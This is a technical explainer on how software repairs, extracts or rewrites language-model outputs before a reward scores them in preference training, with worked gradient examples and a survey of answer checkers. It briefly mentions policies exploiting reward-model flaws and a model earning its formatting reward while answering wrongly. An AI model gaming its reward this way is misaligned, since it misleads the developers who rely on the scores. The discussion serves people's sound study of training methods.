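# Repairing or post-processing model outputs before they are scored in preference training

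## How an output passes from the model to its reward

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using scores or comparisons of its answers. The model writes an answer, a scorer rates it, and an update makes similar answers more or less likely. In many systems, other software changes the answer before it is scored, so the score applies to a text that differs from what the model wrote. The software may cut the text short, extract one field, close a bracket or rewrite a sentence.

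Suppose a developer asks a model for three numbers in JSON, a text format programs use to exchange data, and the model returns `{"items": [1, 2, 3,]}`. The numbers are right, but JSON forbids a comma after the last item, so a strict parser (the program that turns the text into data) rejects the whole output. A repair library then deletes the comma. AI SDK's *Repair Malformed JSON with jsonrepair*, a guide for application developers, lists this fix among those the jsonrepair library can make. An automatic checker then compares `{"items": [1, 2, 3]}` with the reference answer and gives it full marks.

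Training should surely reinforce the numbers, but the model also wrote the comma, and the usual update raises the probability of everything in a rewarded answer. If the developer withholds the reward, the same update lowers the probability of three correct numbers because of one character. If the developer reinforces the repaired line instead, the model gets credit for a line it didn't write.

*Aegis* (2025), which trains a model to find the faulty agent in a team of AI agents, gives invalid JSON a negative reward, whatever answer it contains.

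### From tokens to an update

A language model writes in tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At every step it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampler draws one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, treat the model as a *policy*, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that picks actions. The prompt and the text so far make up the situation, and the next token is the action. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

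$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2}) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Multiplying hundreds of small numbers is awkward, so training code adds their logarithms instead. The *log-probability* of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

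The *raw output* is the exact sequence of tokens that the policy sampled, and the *processed output* is what software produces from it. A log-probability belongs to one exact sequence of tokens, so adding or removing a comma changes it. Even two identical strings can have different log-probabilities, because the same characters can be split into tokens in more than one way.

The reward comes from one of several kinds of scorer. A *reward model* is a language model refitted to return a single number for a prompt and an answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard recipe. People compare two answers to the same prompt $x$, and training assumes that they prefer answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $r$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between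 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Some developers instead prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the answers.

Where an answer is simply right or wrong, an *automatic checker* can score it without a learned model. Lambert's example is the sum of the primes below 20. The model reasons its way to `\boxed{77}`, a short search pattern extracts the 77, and a comparison with the known answer yields a reward of 1. For program code, the checker runs tests. The reward model, judge and checker each score the text that the pipeline passes to them, without access to any earlier version of it.

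*Policy-gradient* training turns the scores into changes of the parameters. Its core is one formula for the direction in which the average reward $J$ rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

For each sampled token, the gradient term gives the parameter change that would make that token more likely. The *advantage* $A_t$ sets the sign and size of the step, so a negative advantage makes the token less likely. The expectation is over outputs that the policy itself sampled, and a line that a library has edited is no longer such a sample.

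The advantage is the reward minus a *baseline*, which is usually the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged and removes much of the noise, but it also makes each answer's advantage depend on the rewards of the others. Suppose the policy answers one prompt four times: right and valid, right with a stray comma, wrong and valid, wrong with a stray comma. With repair, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the right answer with the comma has an advantage of +0.5. If invalid JSON scores zero instead, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and the same answer has an advantage of −0.25, which reverses the direction of its update.

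Most of the policy-gradient training discussed here uses one of two algorithms. The first, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), often takes several steps on one batch of samples, so it multiplies each advantage by an *importance weight*: the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, PPO stops moving the token's probability further in the direction the advantage favours. Its baseline comes from a value function, an additional copy of the model that predicts at each token the reward still to come.

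*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) does not use the value function. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It uses the result as the advantage for every token in that answer, so the stray comma gets the same credit as the digits.

Either algorithm can include a *KL penalty*, which subtracts from the reward a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began. The divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference model. This keeps the policy from exploiting the flaws of an imperfect reward model. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the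 penalty because the runs grew longer and the reward functions became harder to exploit.

All of this is *on-policy* training: the updates use outputs that the current policy has just sampled. In *off-policy* training the outputs come from elsewhere, for instance from people, another model or an earlier version of the policy. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) usually belongs to the off-policy kind. It needs no reward model and no fresh samples, only *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Let $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for the amount by which an answer's log-probability has risen above its value under the reference model. For one pair the loss is

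$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big)$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and it depends only on this gap. Lambert notes that in practice both answers often become less likely, the rejected one more so. The loss does not depend on who wrote the answers, so a developer can use a corrected text as the chosen answer and the policy's own attempt as the rejected one.

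### What the software changes

The kinds of processing run, roughly, from a cut at the end of a text to new sentences in the middle of it.

*Truncation* keeps the beginning of an output and drops the rest. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reconstructs the code OpenAI used to train models on human preferences in 2019. For style tasks, the policy always wrote 24 tokens. The code looked for a period from the 16th token on, replaced everything after that period with padding, and ran the reward model on the shortened text. This was a crude way to make responses end with a complete sentence, which made them easier for human raters to compare.

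*Extraction* keeps one piece of the output, such as the 77 in the box. The hundreds of reasoning tokens before it don't directly affect the score, but the training update also applies to them.

*Canonicalization* converts different ways of writing the same answer to a standard form, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal. The evaluation code for *GutenOCR* (2026), a model that reads documents and locates each piece of text on the page, does this for field names by renaming any key containing "box" to `bbox`. The code also clips coordinates to the edges of the image. This goes beyond canonicalization and can improve the answer, because a box that runs off the page is a different answer from one that stops at the edge.

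*Validation with rejection* fits the order badly, because it overrides the score and leaves the output unchanged. OpenAI's 2019 code gave a fixed reward of −1 to any response without a period in the required stretch. *VideoBrain* (2026), which trains a model to choose frames from long videos, gives zero reward to any output that fails its format check, without checking whether the answer is correct. When the format check was switched off, the model tended to make many redundant tool calls, and it would still have earned a reward if it happened to reach the right answer.

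A check of this kind differs from a bonus for good formatting. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, describes a model that earned its formatting reward while getting the problems wrong. The guide recommends multiplying the correctness reward by the format term instead of adding the two, so that a wrong answer scores equally badly however well it is formatted.

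*Constrained decoding* intervenes while the model is generating the output. At each step, software blocks the tokens that a grammar or schema does not allow and rescales the probabilities of the others. The list of allowed tokens is the *mask*. The result can differ from what a repair would have produced. In the opening case, the grammar allows the comma after the 3 because the list might continue, but it forbids a closing bracket right after the comma. Unless the schema also limits the list to three items, the policy then has to add a fourth, which makes a correct answer wrong.

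*Format repair* turns an invalid output into a valid one. The PyPI page for the Python library *json_repair* gives the example of a record about a user named Ada that has a stray comma and no closing brace. The library tries the strict parser first and, when that fails, removes the comma and adds the brace. Given a schema, it also converts the text `"1"` to the number 1, drops fields that the schema disallows and fills in missing values. These filled-in values become part of the answer even though the model did not write them. In strict mode, the library raises an error on many structural faults instead of guessing. According to AI SDK, repair cannot help with data that is valid JSON but wrong.

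*Partial rewriting* replaces some of the content. The pipeline behind *StageWell* (2026), a Chinese collection of supportive conversations, has both a repair prompt and a rewriting prompt. With the repair prompt, a language model fills in missing brackets, quotation marks and commas, but must not turn the content into a new judgment. With the rewriting prompt, it writes a better version of the part of a reply that acknowledges the user's distress. *StageWell* uses both to build data, but either operation could also be applied before a reward model scores an output. A high score after rewriting would then be due in large part to the model that did the rewriting.

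### Scored, updated, deployed

When a pipeline repairs its outputs, what the policy learns depends on three decisions that the word "post-processing" tends to conflate.

One decision is which text the scorer reads. In the opening case it makes the difference between full marks and none.

The developer also has to choose which tokens receive the update, which is a separate choice from which text to score. The same score for the repaired line can train the policy in three different ways. The developer can apply the reward to all the tokens the policy sampled, leave the comma out of the update, or swap in the tokens of the clean line.

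The remaining decision is which text the user gets after deployment. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent that issues its shell commands as JSON. Its parser already added missing closing braces, but it rejected commands containing C code with unescaped quotation marks. A new repair step escapes those marks when normal parsing fails. With such a parser, a formatting slip may not affect the user, but if the same model sends its output to a customer's strict parser, each slip causes a failed request. A developer who trains with repair switched on is therefore relying, knowingly or not, on the deployed software to make similar repairs.

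Evaluators face the same problem when they report a score. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tests language models in a game between a hider and a seeker. In one set of conditions, the software repaired 24 of 5,000 decisions. In another, one of 1,000 actions came from a random fallback after the model left its response incomplete. The paper keeps that round in the results and labels the score "deployed-system payoff" to distinguish it from the performance of the model's correctly parsed actions alone. The two can hardly differ by much with so few interventions, but they could differ widely early in training, when a policy may break its format far more often.

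Developers who have to make these decisions can take one of four positions:

- Score the repaired output, and apply the reward to the tokens that the policy sampled.
- Score the raw output, exactly as the policy wrote it.
- Restrict generation with constrained decoding, so that no output needs repair.
- Train on the corrected text itself, as a model answer to imitate or as the chosen half of a preference pair.

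## What the policy is taught when its output is changed before scoring

Three of those four positions leave generation unrestricted, and they differ in which text the scorer reads and which text the update applies to. Write $y$ for the raw output, $g$ for the processing and $r$ for the reward, so that $g(y)$ is the processed output and $r(g(y))$ its score. (This $g$ has nothing to do with the log-probability gap in the DPO loss.) Everything here concerns one prompt, so the formulas leave out $x$. The rules are:

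1. *Repaired scoring*: score $g(y)$ and update $y$.
2. *Raw scoring*: score $y$ and update $y$.
3. *Substitution*: score $g(y)$ and update $g(y)$.

Substitution is the policy-gradient way of training on the corrected text. DPO on repaired pairs has the same aim but a different loss.

### Which objective each rule follows

A developer who chooses repaired scoring wants a high average reward after processing:

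$$J_{\text{rep}}(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(g(y))$$

Training changes how often the policy writes each text. It does not change what the repair library does to that text or how the scorer rates the result, so only $\pi_\theta$ has a derivative. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla J_{\text{rep}} = \sum_y r(g(y))\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(g(y))\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big]$$

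The right-hand side is the repaired-scoring update, so this update gives the true gradient of expected reward after processing, even though the scorer receives only the processed output.

The same problem arises in robotics, where a policy may command more torque than a motor can deliver, and software clips the command to the allowed range. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general model of cases where the executed action differs from the chosen one. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) justifies clipping in the usual way, by treating it as part of the environment. *MA-FPPO* (2026), on training several agents together, proves the gradient formula for any fixed deterministic map that does not depend on the policy's parameters.

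Language-model training often uses repaired scoring without calling it that. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), the reward code strips simple LaTeX wrappers, accepts lists in JSON or Python notation, and turns tuples into lists before it compares an answer with the correct one. A match earns a reward of 1, which GRPO applies to the model's original response. This reward gives the model no reason to prefer either notation, which is presumably what the developers want.

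If $g(y_1) = g(y_2)$, then $y_1$ and $y_2$ earn the same reward, however badly formed one of them is. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. They study filters that move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. These filters map many unsafe actions to the same safe action, and all of them earn the same return, so the return doesn't show how far the original action was from the safe one.

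The objective for raw scoring is $J_{\text{raw}}(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$, and the same steps give the gradient $\mathbb{E}[\,r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\,]$. The policy learns to write text that scores well without being changed first.

For substitution, let $q(z)$ be the probability that the processed output is $z$. It is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y)$ over all raw outputs $y$ that the software turns into $z$. The expected update is

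$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(g(y))\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(g(y)) \,\big] = \sum_z q(z)\, r(z)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z)$$

The raw-scoring gradient has $\pi_\theta(z)$ where this sum has $q(z)$. The repaired-scoring gradient pairs $q(z)$ with $\nabla \log q(z)$, because $J_{\text{rep}} = \sum_z q(z)\, r(z)$. Substitution combines the frequencies of $q$ with the log-probabilities of $\pi_\theta$, so the result is generally the gradient of neither objective. Eisenach, Yang and colleagues (2018) write in *Marginal Policy Gradients* that, when actions are clipped, updating on the unclipped action has unnecessarily high variance and updating on the clipped one is off-policy.

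Their own method credits the processed action and uses $\nabla \log q$. On average, it gives the same update as repaired scoring, but with less noise. Fujita and Maeda (2018) had proved this in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* for commands clipped to an interval, and their version generally outperformed the ordinary estimator on simulated control tasks. For a motor command at its limit, $q$ is easy to compute because it is the area under one tail of a bell curve. Computing it for text would require summing the probabilities of every malformed string that the library would turn into the same clean one, and nobody can list them all.

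### One prompt with three possible answers

Suppose that the policy has only three possible answers to the earlier JSON request:

| Output | Text | Probability | Raw reward | Reward after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, valid and right | `{"items": [1, 2, 3]}` | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, malformed A | `{"items": [1, 2, 3,]}` | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| C, valid and wrong | `{"items": [1, 2, 4]}` | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

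Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per output, its *logit* $z_k$, with probabilities $\pi(k) = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For the text $y$ used in the update, the derivative of $\log \pi(y)$ with respect to $z_k$ is $1 - \pi(k)$ if $k = y$ and $-\pi(k)$ otherwise. The calculation assumes a deterministic repair, a single small step, and exact expectations instead of a finite sample.

Under both repaired and raw scoring, the terms for logit $k$ add up to $\pi(k)\,(r_k - \bar r)$, where $r_k$ is the reward of output $k$ and $\bar r$ is the average reward. That average is $0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7$ under repaired scoring and 0.1 under raw scoring. Under substitution, the policy writes A or B with probability 0.7, and in both cases the update uses A as the text, with a reward of 1. Output C has a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the update.

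| Logit | Repaired scoring | Raw scoring | Substitution, no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = +0.03 | 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.09 | 0.7 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.63 |
| B | 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = +0.18 | 0.6 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.06 | 0.7 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.42 |
| C | 0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.21 | 0.3 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.03 | 0.7 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.21 |

With repaired scoring, the malformed answer, B, gains probability fastest. A and B have the same advantage, +0.3, but the policy writes B six times as often, so B's logit rises six times as much. The reward goes up, but the probability of the clean answer, A, falls slightly. This is because A's logit rises by only 0.03, less than the probability-weighted average change in the logits, $0.1 \times 0.03 + 0.6 \times 0.18 - 0.3 \times 0.21 = 0.048$.

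*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proves the general version for a policy of this kind. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the first outcome's probability times its advantage, minus the same product for the second. So when two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other. *From Language to Programs* (2017) gives an extreme case, in which two programs earn the same reward but one is 100 times as likely and receives about 99% of the gradient. In the JSON example, this effect weakens as training succeeds, because the advantages of A and B shrink to zero as C disappears.

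Raw scoring moves A and B in the right directions but makes C, the wrong answer, slightly more likely. This happens because C's logit falls by only 0.03, while the weighted average change in the logits is −0.036. B and C both earn zero, but the update lowers B's logit more because B is more common.

A developer can also subtract a penalty $c$ from the reward of any output that needed repair. Such penalties are commonly used in control to address action aliasing. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which penalties proportional to the size of the correction often worked better than constant penalties or none. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) also found that penalizing each intervention improved training on a pendulum and a quadrotor task. In the JSON example, B's logit changes by $0.18 - 0.24c$ and A's by $0.03 + 0.06c$. These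 changes are equal at $c = 0.5$. With a smaller penalty, the malformed form, B, still gains on the clean one, A, in this step. Setting $c = 1$ gives the same rule as raw scoring.

### Why substitution depends on the baseline

For the two rules that update the sampled text, a constant baseline $b$ is neutral on average, and *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the short standard proof:

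$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The proof needs the sampled texts and the log-probabilities to come from the same distribution. Substitution averages over $q$, so the factor $\pi_\theta(z)$ no longer cancels, and even a constant reward moves the policy. Suppose that every output earns 1, including C. The expected change in each logit is then $q(k) - \pi(k)$:

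- A: 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6
- B: 0 − 0.6 = −0.6
- C: 0.3 − 0.3 = 0

The reward contains no information, yet the policy learns to imitate the repair library. Both true gradients would be zero here.

With the baseline set to the average reward, 0.7, the update weights A by +0.3 with probability 0.7 and C by −0.7 with probability 0.3:

- A: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (−0.7) × (−0.1) = 0.189 + 0.021 = +0.21
- B: 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × (−0.7) × (−0.6) = −0.126 + 0.126 = 0
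- C: 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × (−0.7) × 0.7 = −0.063 − 0.147 = −0.21

The strong push against the malformed form is gone. For any baseline $b$, B's logit changes by $-0.42 + 0.6b$, so it rises once $b$ exceeds 0.7. At $b = 1$, the logits of A, B and C change by +0.03, +0.18 and −0.21, the same as under repaired scoring. Right answers then have an advantage of zero, so the whole update comes from C, which the software does not alter.

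Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, turns the update into an estimate of the covariance between the reward and the gradient term. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change a covariance, so the constant reward above would not affect GRPO's update. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's expected update under substitution with a group of $G$ answers is $(G-1)/G$ times (+0.21, 0, −0.21). This update is steadier than one without a baseline, but it still matches neither true gradient.

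Research on off-policy training has found the same dependence. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline adds a term that makes the policy imitate responses from an older version of itself. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, interpret lowering the baseline as a form of caution that is useful when the data cover only some of what the policy could do. With substitution, the data are repaired texts, so lowering the baseline makes the policy imitate the repairs more closely. A developer may well want this, but adjusting the baseline is an odd way to control it.

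### Correcting substitution with an importance weight

An importance weight can remove the mismatch. Under substitution, the text A arrives with probability 0.7, while the policy itself writes it with probability 0.1, so the weight is $0.1/0.7 = 1/7$. Multiplying the no-baseline updates by 1/7 gives

- A: 0.63 / 7 = +0.09
- B: −0.42 / 7 = −0.06
- C: −0.21 / 7 = −0.03

which is raw scoring exactly. In general, the weight $\pi_\theta(z)/q(z)$ replaces $q(z)$ with $\pi_\theta(z)$ in the substitution formula.

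In this example, uncorrected substitution thus gave an update seven times as large as raw scoring did, in the same direction. The directions match only because there is a single right answer. With several right answers, the factor $q(z)/\pi_\theta(z)$ would differ between them, and those the policy most rarely writes cleanly by itself would get the largest boost. The factor varies between prompts for the same reason.

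Adding a baseline spoils the correction. Han and Hu state that importance weights work only if the sampling distribution gives some probability to every output the policy could write. Repair violates this condition because no processed output is ever B. Without a baseline this does no harm, since B's raw reward is zero. With a baseline of 0.1, B should have an advantage of −0.1, but the updates omit it because B is never sampled. The weighted updates are then +0.084, −0.036 and −0.048, so the push against the comma is too weak.

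PPO's importance weight corrects only for the policy's drift since it sampled the batch, so it does not solve the problem. If the training code computes both probabilities on the repaired text, their ratio starts at 1, but the correct weight for A is 1/7.

Computing the right weight for a long text is hard because $q(z)$ includes the probability of every malformed version of $z$. Dividing by the probability of only the raw text the policy wrote is easier, but it counts a clean text once for each raw text that leads to it. If the policy wrote B, the weight is $0.1/0.6$, and if it wrote A, the weight is 1. The expected weight on A is then $0.6 \times (0.1/0.6) + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.2$, twice what it should be.

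The weights also become tiny. Suppose the software repairs a long answer in ten independent places, and at each one the policy would have written the clean version one time in seven. The weight is then $(1/7)^{10}$, or about 4 in a billion, so the answer contributes practically nothing to the update.

Small discrepancies also add noise. The engine that generates text and the engine that trains the model can give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. If the ratio between the two probabilities is 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole output is about 21,000. If it is 0.99 at each token, the whole-output ratio is about 0.00004. Han and Hu note that these whole-output ratios can span several orders of magnitude in long agent runs, so a few samples dominate the average. Cao and colleagues note that the variance typically grows exponentially with length.

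Developers therefore clip the weights or use separate ratios for each token. Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the exact formula multiplies each token's ratio by the ratios of all later tokens. PPO and GRPO use each token's ratio alone, which keeps training stable but biases the update. Clipping has a drawback too, because a baseline then changes the direction of training as well as the noise (*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, 2025).

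### Where training ends with a KL penalty

The calculations so far describe one step. A KL penalty makes it possible to say where training ends up, at least for an ideal policy that can represent any distribution. Let $R(y)$ stand for $r(g(y))$ under repaired scoring and for $r(y)$ under raw scoring. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum of the penalized objective in a few lines. Setting the derivative for each output to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, gives

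$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing the result for A by the result for B removes the unknown constant:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \cdot e^{(R(A) - R(B))/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting policy is the reference model, so its ratio of A to B is 1 to 6. Under repaired scoring, $R(A) = R(B)$, so the exponential equals 1 and the optimum keeps the ratio at 1 to 6, even with more training or a smaller $\beta$. Under raw scoring, the rewards differ by 1, so the ratio shifts by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

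With $\beta = 0.5$, that factor is about 7.4. Raw scoring leaves A at 45%, B at 37% and C at 18%, while repaired scoring leaves A at 14%, B at 81% and C at 5%. Repaired scoring is much better at removing wrong answers because it learns from all the right ones, but it does not teach the policy to fix the comma. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. The policy then gives the clean answer more than 99.9% of the time under raw scoring and one time in seven under repaired scoring.

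The ratio can change before the policy reaches the optimum. The policy and the reference model are identical at the start, so the penalty has no effect on the first step, which favours B as in the table. The penalty then pulls the ratio back. Without a penalty, every split between A and B is equally good under repaired scoring, so the split the policy reaches depends on its starting point and the course of training.

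*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps explain why the ratio stays the same. It splits the divergence into three parts: changes in the total probability of correct answers, in the shares among correct answers, and in the shares among wrong ones. If the checker scores repaired text, A and B both count as correct. Moving probability from B to A then raises the penalty from the second part and earns no reward.

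The paper's method penalizes only that second part, so that training doesn't eliminate valid alternative solutions. At the method's optimum, the policy gives all its probability to correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference policy. If outputs were repaired before scoring, A would get 1/7 and B would get 6/7, so the method would preserve the stray comma along with the useful variety it is meant to protect.

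Adding the KL penalty to substitution does not determine B's logit either. Cao and colleagues show that an off-policy update without whole-output weights can still leave the optimal policy unchanged if its reward includes the KL penalty and it uses the right baseline, which the group average supplies. In the three-output example, such an update brings the ratio of A to C to its optimum, but B's logit stays where it started because the update never trains on B.

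### Long texts and changeable rewriters

A real language model has a logit for each possible next token instead of each complete text, and A and B share every token up to the 3. The three outputs can be redrawn as two decisions. The policy first chooses right or wrong numbers, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. After right numbers it writes a closing bracket with probability 1/7 or a comma with probability 6/7. If each decision has its own logits, the expected updates are:

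| Rule | Right numbers | Bracket instead of comma |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired scoring | +0.21 | 0 |
| Raw scoring | +0.03 | +0.086 |
| Substitution, no baseline | +0.21 | +0.60 |
| Substitution, baseline 0.7 | +0.21 | +0.18 |

(The alternative in each decision gets the same number with a minus sign.)

Repaired scoring no longer favours B over A in expectation. It changes the probabilities of the numbers but not of the comma. Raw scoring no longer makes the wrong numbers more likely, as it did with three separate logits. Both side effects came from treating each complete text as one choice. A real model is somewhere in between, because its decisions share parameters and an update to one affects others. In both versions, though, repaired scoring gives the policy no reason to switch from the comma to the bracket.

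Training also can't compute exact expectations in practice. With GRPO and repaired scoring, a sampled comma gets the same upward push as the numbers before it. These pushes cancel only on average, so in a small group the policy drifts at random between the two forms. Under raw scoring, each malformed answer with a negative advantage pushes down its correct numbers along with its comma. The numbers become more likely on average only because clean answers outweigh this effect, and a group may easily contain no clean answers.

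If a language model rewrites each output by sampling, the same $y$ can lead to different texts. As long as the rewriter's parameters stay fixed, repaired scoring still gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, with $r(g(y))$ replaced by its average over the possible rewrites, though the sampling adds noise.

Rewriting outputs before scoring can weaken the training signal. If the rewriter corrects the wrong answer C half the time, C's average reward rises to 0.5 and the overall average to 0.85. The three updates become +0.015, +0.09 and −0.105, half of what they were. If the rewriter always produced the right answer, every answer would get full reward, all three updates would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

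With substitution, a strong rewriter instead teaches the policy to imitate its texts, including ones the policy would almost never have written. Those texts have importance weights close to zero, so using the weights to correct the mismatch would remove most of what the policy learns from the rewriter.

The derivation of repaired scoring fails in one case, which is when the rewriter changes along with the policy, for instance because the same model first writes a draft and then corrects it. The processing now depends on $\theta$, and the gradient gains a second term. If $\rho_\theta(z \mid y)$ is the probability that the model rewrites $y$ as $z$, the full gradient is

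$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta,\; z \sim \rho_\theta(\cdot \mid y)}\Big[\, r(z)\, \big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) + \nabla \log \rho_\theta(z \mid y)\big) \Big]$$

The developer then has to train on the tokens of the correction as well as those of the draft. Crediting the correction is legitimate here, unlike with substitution, because the model sampled the correction itself and the update uses the correction's probability given the draft. If the update leaves out the correction's tokens, the model learns to write drafts that suit the way it currently corrects them, even though that changes with every training step.

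## The case for scoring the repaired output

Applications built on language models often clean up an output before anyone uses it. For structured data, AI SDK recommends generating the text, repairing it, parsing it and then checking it against the schema. If every request goes through these steps, a reward that depends on an error the repair fixes, such as a stray comma, measures something the user never sees. Defenders of repaired scoring therefore treat the repair step as part of the product and reward the final output.

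Supporters of repair also argue that a strict parser combines two skills, solving the task and formatting the answer, in one score. A model that can't add and a model that adds correctly but forgets a bracket both get zero, so the developer can't tell from the score which skill is missing.

Checkers for mathematical answers already work largely this way, and most of the evidence comes from them.

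### How a checker finds and compares an answer

*Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a typical procedure for MATH, a collection of competition problems whose answers can be arbitrary formulas:

1. *Extraction.* The checker takes the contents of the last `\boxed{}` in the output, matching braces so that a fraction inside the box stays whole. If there is no box, it accepts an explicit phrase such as "the final answer is X".
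2. *Normalization.* It rewrites the answer and the reference under two sets of conventions, which unify fractions and roots and remove units, currency signs and the comma in 1,000. A match under either set is enough.
3. *Numeric comparison.* If both are real numbers, they may differ by at most $10^{-6}$.
4. *Symbolic comparison.* Algebra software subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies. A difference of zero counts as a match. Each attempt stops after five seconds, because some model outputs make the simplification run almost without end.

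Some checkers canonicalize further. The matcher in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) ignores the order of terms in a sum and can compare just the right-hand side of an equation, so that "x = 5" matches "5". Each such rule can also introduce bugs. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares five mathematics checkers and finds that one tended to lose information while parsing, for example by dropping the exponent from a boxed $a^2$.

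For program code, the checker usually extracts what is between the triple-backtick lines of a markdown code fence, discards the explanation around it, and runs tests on the code. If the output is an edit to an existing file, the software must also find the passage to change. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained an agent whose editing tool replaces one exact string with another. Even under their best training setup, about 15% of its edits failed. A tolerant matcher ignores differences such as trailing spaces when it searches for the old text, so it can apply an edit whose content is right but that an exact matcher would reject. It can also change the wrong passage if several look alike.

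### How often strict rules reject correct answers

Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}` and the model ends its solution with a full sentence, so the extracted answer is `\frac{1}{2}.` with a full stop. A strict matcher gives this a reward of zero, while a matcher that first strips final punctuation gives it full marks.

This happens in widely used software. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so every rejection was an error. Math-Verify, Hugging Face's library for comparing mathematical answers, rejected the fraction with the full stop in both configurations tested, and it also rejected the fraction followed by a line break. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of all the rewrites, and the two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the pairs. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the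 failures in the default configuration. Models don't produce all of these variants equally often, so the figures don't estimate how many correct answers a training run loses.

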